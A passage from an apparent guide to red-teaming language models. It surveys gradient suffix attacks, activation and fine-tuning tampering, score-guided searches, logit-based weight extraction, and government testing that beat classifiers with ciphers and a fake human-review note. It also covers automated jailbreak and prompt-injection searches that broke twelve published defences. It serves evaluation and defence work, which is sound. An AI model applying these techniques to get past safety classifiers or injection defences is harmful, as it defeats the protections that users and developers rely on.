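Work published in 2026 has improved gradient attacks, however. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* replaces GCG's gradient with a prediction that takes less compute, and the resulting suffixes worked much better than random ones. The researchers fitted the predictor on records of GCG runs, so the method still needs weights. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* uses the model's activations to guide the search for a suffix, also partly to save compute.

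*Claudini* (2026) reports the largest gains. Its researchers gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attacks and a fixed computing budget, and asked them to invent a better algorithm. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI built to classify messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best methods from two independent agent runs got 30 and 32 of the 40 past the classifier, compared with 19 for the best published method.

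The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attack had to make it print the word "Hacked" instead of doing what its user asked. The best agent-designed method succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best older method, after automated tuning, succeeded on 82%. The agents had developed their method on unrelated, smaller models, with random strings as the target output.

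The agents achieved their results mostly by recombining known ideas. TAO-Attack's direction-first ranking, used alone, beat the classifier on 30% of the queries, and MAC, which smooths the gradient from round to round, beat it on 40%. In the run that reached 75%, the agent's best method combined the two. This suggests that part of the weakness of gradient attacks on text came from poor tuning, so a failed run of standard GCG is weak evidence that a defence works.

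The study does not settle how its attacks compare with black-box methods. The researchers compared them with other optimisers but not with systems like TAP. Both targets were also short, fixed outputs (a "safe" verdict and the word "Hacked"), which suit a method that forces particular tokens. Making an agent send the right file to the right address is harder to express as one target string.

One such attack takes little computation. Each attack on the classifier was allowed 3 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, which a chip sustaining 10^15 operations a second would complete in five minutes. Real chips run slower than their rated speed, but an attacker with the weights could still make many attempts.

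This matters to the company for objective B, getting forbidden content past the classifiers. If the company's input classifier is a published open-weight model, an employee who finds out which one can download it and prepare a suffix at home, where the company can't see the failed attempts. The red team should run that attack too. Even if the suffix defeats the classifier, the request still has to be intelligible to the rented model, and the reply has to pass the developer's output classifier. The team can test those stages only by sending queries.

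### Changing the activations

An attacker who controls the running model can change its internal values directly instead of searching for text that works. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and each layer then computes activations from those of the layer before. The attacker can add a small set of numbers to the embeddings, or to the activations halfway through the model, and use the gradient to choose them. These numbers vary continuously, as pixel values do, so the search avoids the difficulty of swapping whole tokens.

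There may be no text that would produce the altered activations, so a success doesn't show that a user of the product could get the same reply. It does show that the model still has the ability to produce it, which is what the team needs to know when the objective is to find the worst the model can do.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards on a model with public weights, but there the attack is also realistic because anyone who downloads the model can alter it. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive tampering, names two methods that have made tampering possible with few resources. Abliteration finds the direction in the activations associated with refusing and removes it from the model. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added parameters while leaving the original weights unchanged.

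### Fine-tuning as an attack

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks on a model's input with attacks on the model itself. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods, each meant to remove its knowledge of biology with dangerous uses. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They tested the models for this knowledge with multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

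Each model then underwent five input attacks, including GCG and AutoPrompt, and six tampering attacks, which altered embeddings or activations, pruned weights, or fine-tuned the model on harmless text or on biology papers. Every attack had to work for any question, so that it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer. The table gives results for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods. The last column gives a conversation quality score from 0 to 1.

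| Model | Correct before attack | After best input attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

A team that could only change the model's inputs would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, even if its attacks included gradient-guided searches. Tampering with the model brought back nearly all of that knowledge. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points on six of the eight methods. Only tamper attack resistance held up, but it had ruined the model's ability to converse.

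Fine-tuning on biology papers probably restores access to knowledge that unlearning had left in place, rather than teaching it to the model. So few examples could hardly teach a general subject from scratch, and the recovered scores come close to the original 70%. For an open-weight model the distinction matters little, because anyone who downloads it can get the knowledge by fine-tuning it either way.

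Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering can help predict how a model will fare against untried input attacks. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own unpublished input attacks, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. So fine-tuning usually gives a conservative estimate of what input attacks could extract. It fell short on five models, however, so it doesn't guarantee an upper bound, and all 65 came from one small model. It can also overstate the danger of a closed product, whose users can't modify the weights unless the provider sells fine-tuning.

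### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who cannot build a comparable model from scratch. The "worst case" in the title is therefore the worst that this particular attacker could do.

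The team first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. The team then trained it separately for biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used a web browser and specialist data, and the cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal benchmark except one, where it scored a point higher. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, training slightly improved scores on professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin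 of error. In five simulated networks, where a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, every model scored 0% without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

OpenAI's released model scored zero on a biology benchmark about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer the questions. After further training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. OpenAI tested the altered model because testing the released version alone would have measured its willingness to answer rather than its knowledge.

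Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals, so specialist training seems to have added less. A red team might therefore learn much of what it needs about worst-case capability without the weights, if the developer supplies a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes it refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside evaluators can query such a model through black-box access. They still expect activations, gradients and fine-tuning to catch dangerous capabilities that queries miss. When the weights are public, the objective is to find out how much work it takes to strip the safeguards from the released model, and testing a helpful-only model doesn't measure that.

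Wallace and colleagues acknowledge limits to the OpenAI result. Their training sets were small, their agents used simple tools, and they did not give rival open models the same treatment, so those models' worst cases may be worse than reported. OpenAI also ran the main tests on a model that it wanted to release. The conclusion depends, too, on when OpenAI ran the tests. TamperBench noted in February 2026 that leading developers were warning that their closed models might be crossing dangerous thresholds, with open models only several months behind. A developer can repeat the tests as attacks improve, but it can restrict the model in response to new results only if it has kept the weights private, because it can't recall released copies.

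## Attacks that use partial access

A developer can give testers partial access, which lets them do more than send prompts and read replies but doesn't include the model's weights. It may include extra information about each reply, such as token probabilities, or controls, such as a switch that turns off a classifier.

### Searching with a score

GCG needs a gradient only to rank possible token swaps, and token probabilities are enough to measure them. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, dropped the ranking and used a much simpler method called random search:

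1. Put the forbidden request into a hand-written prompt and add a 25-token suffix.
2. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
3. Read the log-probability of "Sure" as the first token of the reply.
4. Keep the change if the log-probability has risen, undo it if not, and go back to step 2.

They allowed up to 10,000 rounds and ten fresh starts, although one start was usually enough. The first few rounds might look like this (the numbers are invented).

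| Round | Log-probability of "Sure" | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −12.0 | 0.0006% | |
| 1 | −12.6 | 0.0003% | Undo |
| 2 | −11.1 | 0.0015% | Keep |
| 3 | −11.5 | 0.0010% | Undo |
| 4 | −9.8 | 0.0055% | Keep |

After four rounds, "Sure" is nine times as likely as at the start, when it began about one reply in 163,000. It is still so rare that a tester who sees only text would almost certainly have read five refusals.

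A simplified example shows how much the score matters. Suppose an attack works only with ten particular words in ten positions, and each position has 100 candidates. If the score rises with every correct word, the tester can settle one position at a time and needs at most 1,000 trials. If the only feedback is yes or no for the whole set, the tester may need up to 100^10 trials. Finding a real suffix is easier than this, since many different ones work, and black-box attackers have better methods than blind guessing. But with only yes-or-no feedback, this kind of search has nothing to guide it until an attempt succeeds.

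Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the reply 10 out of 10. On Llama-3-Instruct-8B, the hand-written prompt alone never succeeded, but adding random search made it succeed on every request. On GPT-4 Turbo, the prompt alone succeeded on 28% of requests. The full method succeeded on 96%, but it also started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

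The search used the score to improve a prompt, but a person first had to find a good one to start from. On GPT-4o, the standard prompt succeeded in 0% of cases and random search barely improved it, whereas a prompt written for that model succeeded in 72% of cases before any search and 100% after. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, a different style of prompt succeeded in 90% of cases without any search.

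Two features of OpenAI's interface hindered the search. It returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but this mattered little because the researchers could usually word the prompt so that "Sure" was among them. The larger problem was that identical queries to GPT-4 Turbo returned different log-probabilities, even with settings that should have made the output deterministic, so the search sometimes kept a change that had only seemed to help.

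Anthropic's interface gave no log-probabilities, so the researchers could not run random search on Claude. It did let customers write the beginning of the model's reply, a feature called prefilling. With prefilling and the hand-written prompt, the researchers reached a 100% attack success rate on every Claude model they tried without needing the search, though the judge wrongly counted some Claude 2.1 replies as successes.

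These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that a reply with a perfect score might still be useless to an attacker. The method works with any score that a tester can query repeatedly.

### Scores from a safety classifier

A safety classifier usually produces a score and blocks whatever exceeds a threshold. Suppose the company's input classifier has a threshold of 0.5, and a forbidden request scores 0.97 while a reworded version scores 0.81. An employee sees the same block notice both times, but a tester who can see the scores knows that the rewording helped and can use them to run the same keep-or-undo search. The scores also show how narrowly a message passed, so one passing at 0.49 is a weaker finding than one passing at 0.02.

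With each classifier's verdict, the tester also learns whether a classifier or the model stopped a request.

However, a falling score can mislead, because the easiest way to lower it is to change the request until it no longer asks for anything forbidden. The team therefore also needs to check that the reworded request still means the same thing, and it can do this with a helpful-only model. If that model, with the classifiers off, gives a useful forbidden answer to the new wording, the request has kept its meaning.

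### Testing the layers separately

With a helpful-only model and a way to turn the classifiers off, a team can test the model's refusals and the classifiers separately. For objective B, getting forbidden content past the classifiers, the team could send the same 100 attack prompts to four versions of the system and count the useful forbidden answers (the counts are invented).

| Version | Useful answers | What the count measures |
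|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, classifiers off | 90 | What the model is able to do |
| Ordinary model, classifiers off | 20 | What gets past the refusal training |
| Helpful-only model, classifiers on | 10 | What gets past the classifiers |
| Ordinary model, classifiers on | 8 | What gets past both |

If the two layers failed independently, the last row would be 90 × (20/90) × (10/90), or about 2. A count of 8 means that wordings that get past the refusal training tend to get past the classifiers too, so the second layer adds less protection than its result alone suggests. Tests of the complete product would have shown the 8 but not the reasons for it. The company would need the developer's help to test any version except the last.

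The team can also use the helpful-only model to judge jailbroken replies. A jailbreak may produce text that looks forbidden but is vague or wrong, and the team can compare it with the helpful-only model's unrestricted answer to the same request.

When the developer won't supply such a model, the tester can sometimes use a fine-tuning service instead, uploading examples of a model complying with forbidden requests and then querying the fine-tuned model. Charnock and colleagues specify unfiltered fine-tuning, because a provider that screens uploaded examples can reject the ones the tester needs.

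A tester who can read the system prompt can find out whether the assistant declines a task because the model can't do it or because the company told it not to. Every company that builds on an API can write the system prompt, and this access can strengthen an attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues had more success against Claude when they placed their instructions in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

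The last of these extras is the raw reasoning text, the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer. Charnock and colleagues note that this text helps evaluators tell a refusal or an apparent underperformance from a real limit of ability, and lets them spot dangerous reasoning behind a harmless answer.

Charnock and colleagues, who propose formal access levels for evaluators, class helpful-only models, classifier switches and raw reasoning as black-box access, because the tester still exchanges only text with the system. Ordinary customers get none of the three, so an attack that depends on them is evidence about a component of the system but doesn't show that a customer could do the same.

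### What an interface gives away

Providers choose what their interfaces return, but they don't always foresee what a customer can work out from the output. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

The final layer is a table of weights that turns the model's last set of activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a model has 2,048 of these activations and 100,000 tokens, all 100,000 scores depend on only 2,048 numbers. When a tester collects the full list of scores for many different prompts, every list after about the first 2,048 is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of lists collected before this happens gives the model's width, which is the number of activations. The tester can also recover the layer's weights from these lists,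 except for a mixing of the columns that can't be determined from the outputs.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a fixed bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used the bonus to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token, until they had recovered scores for the whole vocabulary. Both features had ordinary uses, and the attack needed both to get down to 0.25 queries per score. Without any log-probabilities, the best variant still worked but took 3.7 queries per score.

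The widths were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Carlini and colleagues found the width of one version of gpt-3.5-turbo for about $200. They estimated that extracting the full layer would cost about $2,000, but did not do so. OpenAI had given permission for the work and confirmed the widths. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing this one layer and no obvious way to reach the others, but the attack showed that a customer with query access could extract precise information about a commercial model's weights.

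*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which reported the same leak at about the same time, proposes using it as a signature to identify a model and detect when the provider has changed it. A red team could use such a signature to check that the provider did not change the model during a test.

Probabilities can also carry information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the 20 highest scores and predicted attributes that the query wasn't about. Accuracy was above chance with as few as 100 examples, though lower than with fuller access.

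*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers could also use the loss values that Google's fine-tuning service reported for Gemini models to guide a search for prompt injections. The resulting attacks had success rates of 65% to 82% on a public benchmark.

### What providers expose now

Providers have withdrawn several of these signals. Google restricted the settings of its fine-tuning service in April 2025, after Labunets and colleagues reported their attack. At that time OpenAI still returned the top 20 log-probabilities, and a few smaller providers returned the complete list. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no log-probabilities. Customers also can't change its temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The random search on log-probabilities that Andriushchenko and colleagues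 ran against GPT-4 Turbo is therefore impossible against this model.

OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

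Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hide their models' raw reasoning and return it to the customer only in encrypted form. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary API customer could recover this reasoning from all three companies' models, and that it sometimes contained hazardous information omitted from the visible answer.

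OpenAI now offers more access in one respect. Since 4 June 2026, any API customer can request moderation scores for both the input and the reply. These come from OpenAI's general moderation model, so a low score doesn't guarantee that a message would pass a specialised classifier, such as one for biological weapons. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that all the Gemini models they tested and two Claude 4.5 models still accepted prefilling.

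A red team that plans to use an attack from a 2024 paper should first check what the interface returns for the exact model it will test. Customers of GPT-6 Astra don't get log-probabilities, so an attack that needs them falls outside the threat model if the assumed attacker is a customer. A team that wants log-probabilities for a different objective has to negotiate with OpenAI.

### Joint testing with the US and UK institutes

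Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), did negotiate such access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September 2025, describe the joint work. Anthropic gave its access to both institutes. OpenAI gave the access in the OpenAI column to AISI, to test the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

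| Type of access | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | Helpful-only versions | Helpful-only versions |
| Safeguards before release | Early versions of its classifiers | Prototypes of its safeguard systems |
| Safeguards switched off | Versions from completely unprotected to fully protected | Selected safeguards, and the system that bans accounts |
| Internal signals | Classifier scores in real time | Reasoning text of its internal safety monitors |
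| Documents | Safeguard design, known flaws, detailed content policy | Safeguard design, internal policy on biological misuse |

Anthropic's testers first developed attacks on versions with no safeguards, then refined them against versions with more and more protection. A tester who starts with the finished product can't tell whether an attack failed because it was a bad idea or because a single safeguard stopped it. If an attack works on the unprotected version but fails at the next level, the safeguard added at that level probably stopped it.

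The testers found several ways past Anthropic's classifiers. They avoided detection by adding a false note that a person had already reviewed the material, a flaw Anthropic then patched. They also hid forbidden requests by using ciphers, swapping characters, and splitting a harmful string into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its detection in response. More seriously, they found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. It encoded the whole exchange in a form the classifiers missed, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking that one method. The testers also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became universal.

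AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August 2025. OpenAI fixed some flaws in its software and others in how it enforced its policies, and it retrained some classifiers. AISI had also found product configurations in which harmful material could enter or leave without any moderation check. By the end, according to OpenAI, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags.

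The two companies credit the extra access with much of this. Anthropic reports that the access led to more sophisticated discoveries. The documents let testers concentrate on promising areas instead of "searching blindly", and the scores helped them refine attacks. OpenAI says the access made testing more efficient and believes that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder to reach without it. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also reports that the access benefited the institute's evaluations.

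Neither company reported a comparison group, such as a second team with the same skills and time but only a customer's access. Their explanation is plausible, given how much a score helps a search, but nobody can tell from these accounts how many of the flaws a black-box team would also have found. Both companies also chose which findings to publish and had reason to present the partnership as a success.

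Finding one of the most serious flaws may not have required deep access. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI says that CAISI had early access to the product, which helped it understand the architecture, and later tested the released version. OpenAI doesn't mention CAISI having any of the internal signals that AISI had. CAISI found two software vulnerabilities and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but it then combined them with a prompt injection. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day.

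OpenAI points out that real attackers lack the access AISI had, and that anyone who set off as many moderation flags as AISI did would probably lose their account before finishing the attack. AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off bans for its testers. To find out whether a customer could develop the same jailbreak, OpenAI would have to switch the bans back on and have a new team start from an ordinary account.

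## Attacks that need only the model's replies

A team with an ordinary account usually gets only a reply, a refusal or a block notice from each query. A refusal often includes a reason, which the attacker can try to address in the next attempt, and a partly useful reply suggests that the wording was close to working. Many automated attacks in this setting use a second language model to turn the reply into a score out of ten or advice for the next attempt.

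| Family | What the attacker does | What the attacker uses from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Puts the request into a ready-made wording and sends it | Nothing |
| Transfer attack | Builds a prompt on another model, then sends the finished prompt | Nothing |
| Refinement by an attacker model | Has a language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal | The reply, and a judge model's score for it |
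| Tree search | Has the attacker model write several versions of each prompt and keeps the best | The replies and their scores |
| Evolutionary search | Keeps a pool of prompts, writes variants of some and keeps the strongest | The replies and their scores |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains the attacker model so that successful prompts become more likely | The replies, turned into rewards |
| Human testers | Read the reply, guess why the attempt failed and try something else | The reply, plus anything they know about such systems |

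### Prompts prepared in advance

A fixed template places the request inside wording that has worked before, such as a role-play, or disguises it, for example by encoding it. Each attempt uses one query, and a failed attempt doesn't help the attacker choose the next one.

Templates can still work against weak models, but a model that resists them may be vulnerable to other attacks. Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Its standard injection template succeeded on 30% of tasks against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and on none against GPT-5 Mini. When they replaced the template with a search that adapted the injection's wording, the attack succeeded on 75% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini.

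A related method makes many variants of human-written templates and keeps those that work. Xu and colleagues tried one such tool, GPTFuzzer, on ten models from 2023 to 2025. It succeeded on 92.5% of attempts with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but still 64% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A transfer attack needs no feedback from the target because the attacker does all the searching on a different model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open Vicuna models to make GCG suffixes, which often worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly ever on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that training explained part of the difference, since Vicuna had learned from conversations with ChatGPT.

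More recently, Xu and colleagues built prompts on four models, including DeepSeek-v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and sent them to three others. Prompts from a random search like the one Andriushchenko and colleagues used succeeded 43% of the time on average, compared with 36% for prompts that recast the request using human persuasion techniques and 8% for mutated templates. Some methods succeeded more often on the three target models than on the models used to build the prompts, probably because the targets were less well defended. All three targets were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the attacks would also carry over to a leading closed model.

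For closed systems with strong classifiers, the evidence is mostly a lack of reported successes. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) knew of no earlier automated attack, including transfer attacks, that had found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations with its Claude models, or the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. Most of those attacks had never targeted classifiers, so the lack of successes is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. A red team can reasonably try transfer early, since each finished prompt takes only one query on the target, but it shouldn't conclude much from a failure.

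### An attacker model that reads the refusals

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses one language model to attack another:

1. The attacker model receives the goal and writes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. A judge model scores the reply for how fully it meets the goal.
4. The attacker model reads the prompt, the reply and the score, then writes a new prompt.

The loop ends when the judge reports a success or the budget runs out. Several copies usually run in parallel, so that one poor opening doesn't use up the whole budget.

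TAP, the tree search that Hofer and colleagues compared with GCG, also uses an attacker model and a judge. In each round, the attacker model writes several new versions of every remaining prompt, and the software keeps only the most promising ones. The size of the search depends on the branching factor (the number of new versions per prompt), the width (the number of prompts kept after each round) and the depth (the number of rounds).

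Suppose a search starts from one root, with a branching factor of 3, a width of 4 and a depth of 3. The first round produces 3 prompts, which all fit within the width, so the second produces 9. The software keeps the best 4, and the third produces 12. The search sends at most 3 + 9 + 12 = 24 prompts for one goal. PAIR with 8 parallel copies of 12 rounds sends at most 96.

These budgets are much smaller than GCG's 256,000 evaluations per suffix. An attacker model can change the whole approach between attempts, whereas GCG changes one token at a time. Xu and colleagues counted the tokens each attack used on Llama-3-8B, including any helper models' tokens. PAIR used about 74,000 per goal and random search about 444,000. The persuasion method, which doesn't use the target's replies, used about 14,000.

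PAIR gives inconsistent results, though. Xu and colleagues generated ten PAIR prompts for each of twelve questions, and on nine of the questions some prompts succeeded and others failed. Random search gave mixed results on only one question. A team that runs PAIR once per goal will therefore miss some model failures that a second run would find.

PAIR also works much better on some models than on others. In the same tests, it succeeded on 80% of attempts with Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, but on 14% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An attack called ActorBreaker, which spreads its request over several turns of conversation, reached 35.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues think multi-turn attacks work better because safety training consists mainly of short, single-turn exchanges.

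### Pools of prompts and trained attackers

PAIR mostly builds on its latest attempt, while an evolutionary search keeps a pool of earlier ones. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the software picks some strong prompts and some random ones from the pool and gives them to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the feedback each received. Gemini writes eight new candidates, which the software sends to the target. A critic model scores each result from 1 to 10. The software groups the prompts by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so that one early success doesn't crowd out different approaches.

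The critic's score matters more than the rules for managing the pool. Nasr and colleagues note that the method would be reduced to guessing if it had only a success-or-failure signal. They also found that log-probabilities didn't help this search, so a tester without them loses little here.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write attacks for any goal described in plain language. A larger model first turned each goal into concrete examples, possible disguises and a marking scheme. Qwen3-8B then wrote an attack, the target replied, and a judge model applied the marking scheme. The reward was 1 for a successful attack, 0 for an unsuccessful one and −0.2 for an output with no readable attack. Training made higher-scoring kinds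 of output more likely.

Training raised the attacker's success rate from 33.9% to 85% of attempts at goals it had practised. On goals it had never seen, it improved from 20.9% to 29.4%. The two pairs of figures come from different scoring methods, so the gap between 85% and 29.4% doesn't measure how much skill failed to carry over. For some unseen goals, the pipeline had reworded the goal so heavily that the attacker pursued something the final test didn't check.

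The training set held 36,220 prompts, and the best setting went through it three times, so the target had to answer at least 108,660 attacks. These queries cost little on a model the team runs itself, but the provider of a rented model could charge for them and perhaps ban the team. Most of the cost is in training, and the trained attacker can then write prompts for a new goal at little expense. The targets were all open models, and the researchers evaluated the attacks on two with 8 and 12 billion parameters. The results don't show how well such an attacker would do against a leading closed model.

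### Twelve defences and the attacks that broke them

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using evolutionary search, reinforcement learning, GCG and human testers. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their own tests. The table gives the main results of the automated attacks.

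| Defence | Method | Attack | Signals beyond the target's replies and actions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | Evolutionary search | None | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Evolutionary search | None | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | Token probabilities | 98% |
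| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | GCG | Gradients | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | Token probabilities | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | Token probabilities | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | Evolutionary search | None | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Evolutionary search | The detector's verdict and score | 90% or more for each |
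| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | Evolutionary search | The detector's verdict and score | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model that reads the text can still repeat a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Token probabilities | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's substitute task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Evolutionary search | None | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

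The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, but the attackers often had access to more than text. The reinforcement-learning attacks scored each attempt partly by perplexity, which is calculated from log-probabilities and measures how unlikely a text is under the model. A search that used only the agent's text and actions defeated four defences: Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, Meta-SecAlign and MELON. For RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, the paper's evidence comes entirely from attackers with grey-box or white-box access.

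The attackers were also deliberately given large computing resources, and those using reinforcement learning received each defence's description from its own paper. The search could send up to 800 queries per task, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. With no defence in place, it needed a median of 13 queries to break Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 to break GPT-5 Mini, counting only the tasks on which it succeeded.

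Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker even when access stays the same. Against MELON, the search succeeded on 76% of tasks without this knowledge. Once the attacker model had the full description of the defence, it wrote injections that behaved differently in MELON's two runs, and success rose to 95%.

The high figures don't hold equally for every underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 47% of tasks under Spotlighting and 75% with no defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack would be bound to fail on most of the tasks. They consider these defences, which restrict what the agent can do, suitable for only a limited set of tasks.

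Automated scoring also produced false positives. In the tests on StruQ, the attacker model repeated a string many times, which made the target more likely to echo it and earned a high score without showing any weakness in the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

### Five hundred human testers

For the human part of the study, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of its 40 challenges, participants had to make an agent carry out a planted instruction while it worked on an office task. They typed injections into a text box and watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. The organisers didn't tell them which defence, if any, was present. Shorter successful prompts earned more points, which rewarded people for improving an attack after it first worked.

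The competition and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios. For every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the participants because it sets the combined results of hundreds of people against a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

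The success rate of individual submissions is very different from the result per scenario. With GPT-5 Mini at a low reasoning setting and Spotlighting, only 0.4% of submissions worked. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% worked under Spotlighting, compared with 28.8% without it. The defence is unlikely to have helped attackers that much, and the rates also depend on who entered each challenge and how often they retried. The result per scenario is more useful to an owner who wants to know whether anyone can break the system, since one successful submission is enough.

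Human testers also have knowledge that they couldn't get from any single reply. They may recognise the style of a particular classifier's block notice, or remember which attacks worked on last year's version. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving testers the details of every defence, which doesn't require the owner to give them more access to the model.

### Three Claude models under automated attack

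Nasr and colleagues tested models from 2025. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers more recent ones. It reports attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and some months later on Fable 5.1. The attacker saw only the text of the models' replies. An uncensored open model wrote the attacks, with no human expert involved, to get the models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including copyright infringement, cybersecurity and child safety.

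A fast scoring model flagged apparent successes during the attack, and a panel of five judge models from five companies then reviewed them. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judges classified the reply as harmful.

| Attack | Most prompts per goal | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 24 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Refinement (PAIR) | 96 | 7.7% (partial run) | 4.7% (partial run) | Not run |
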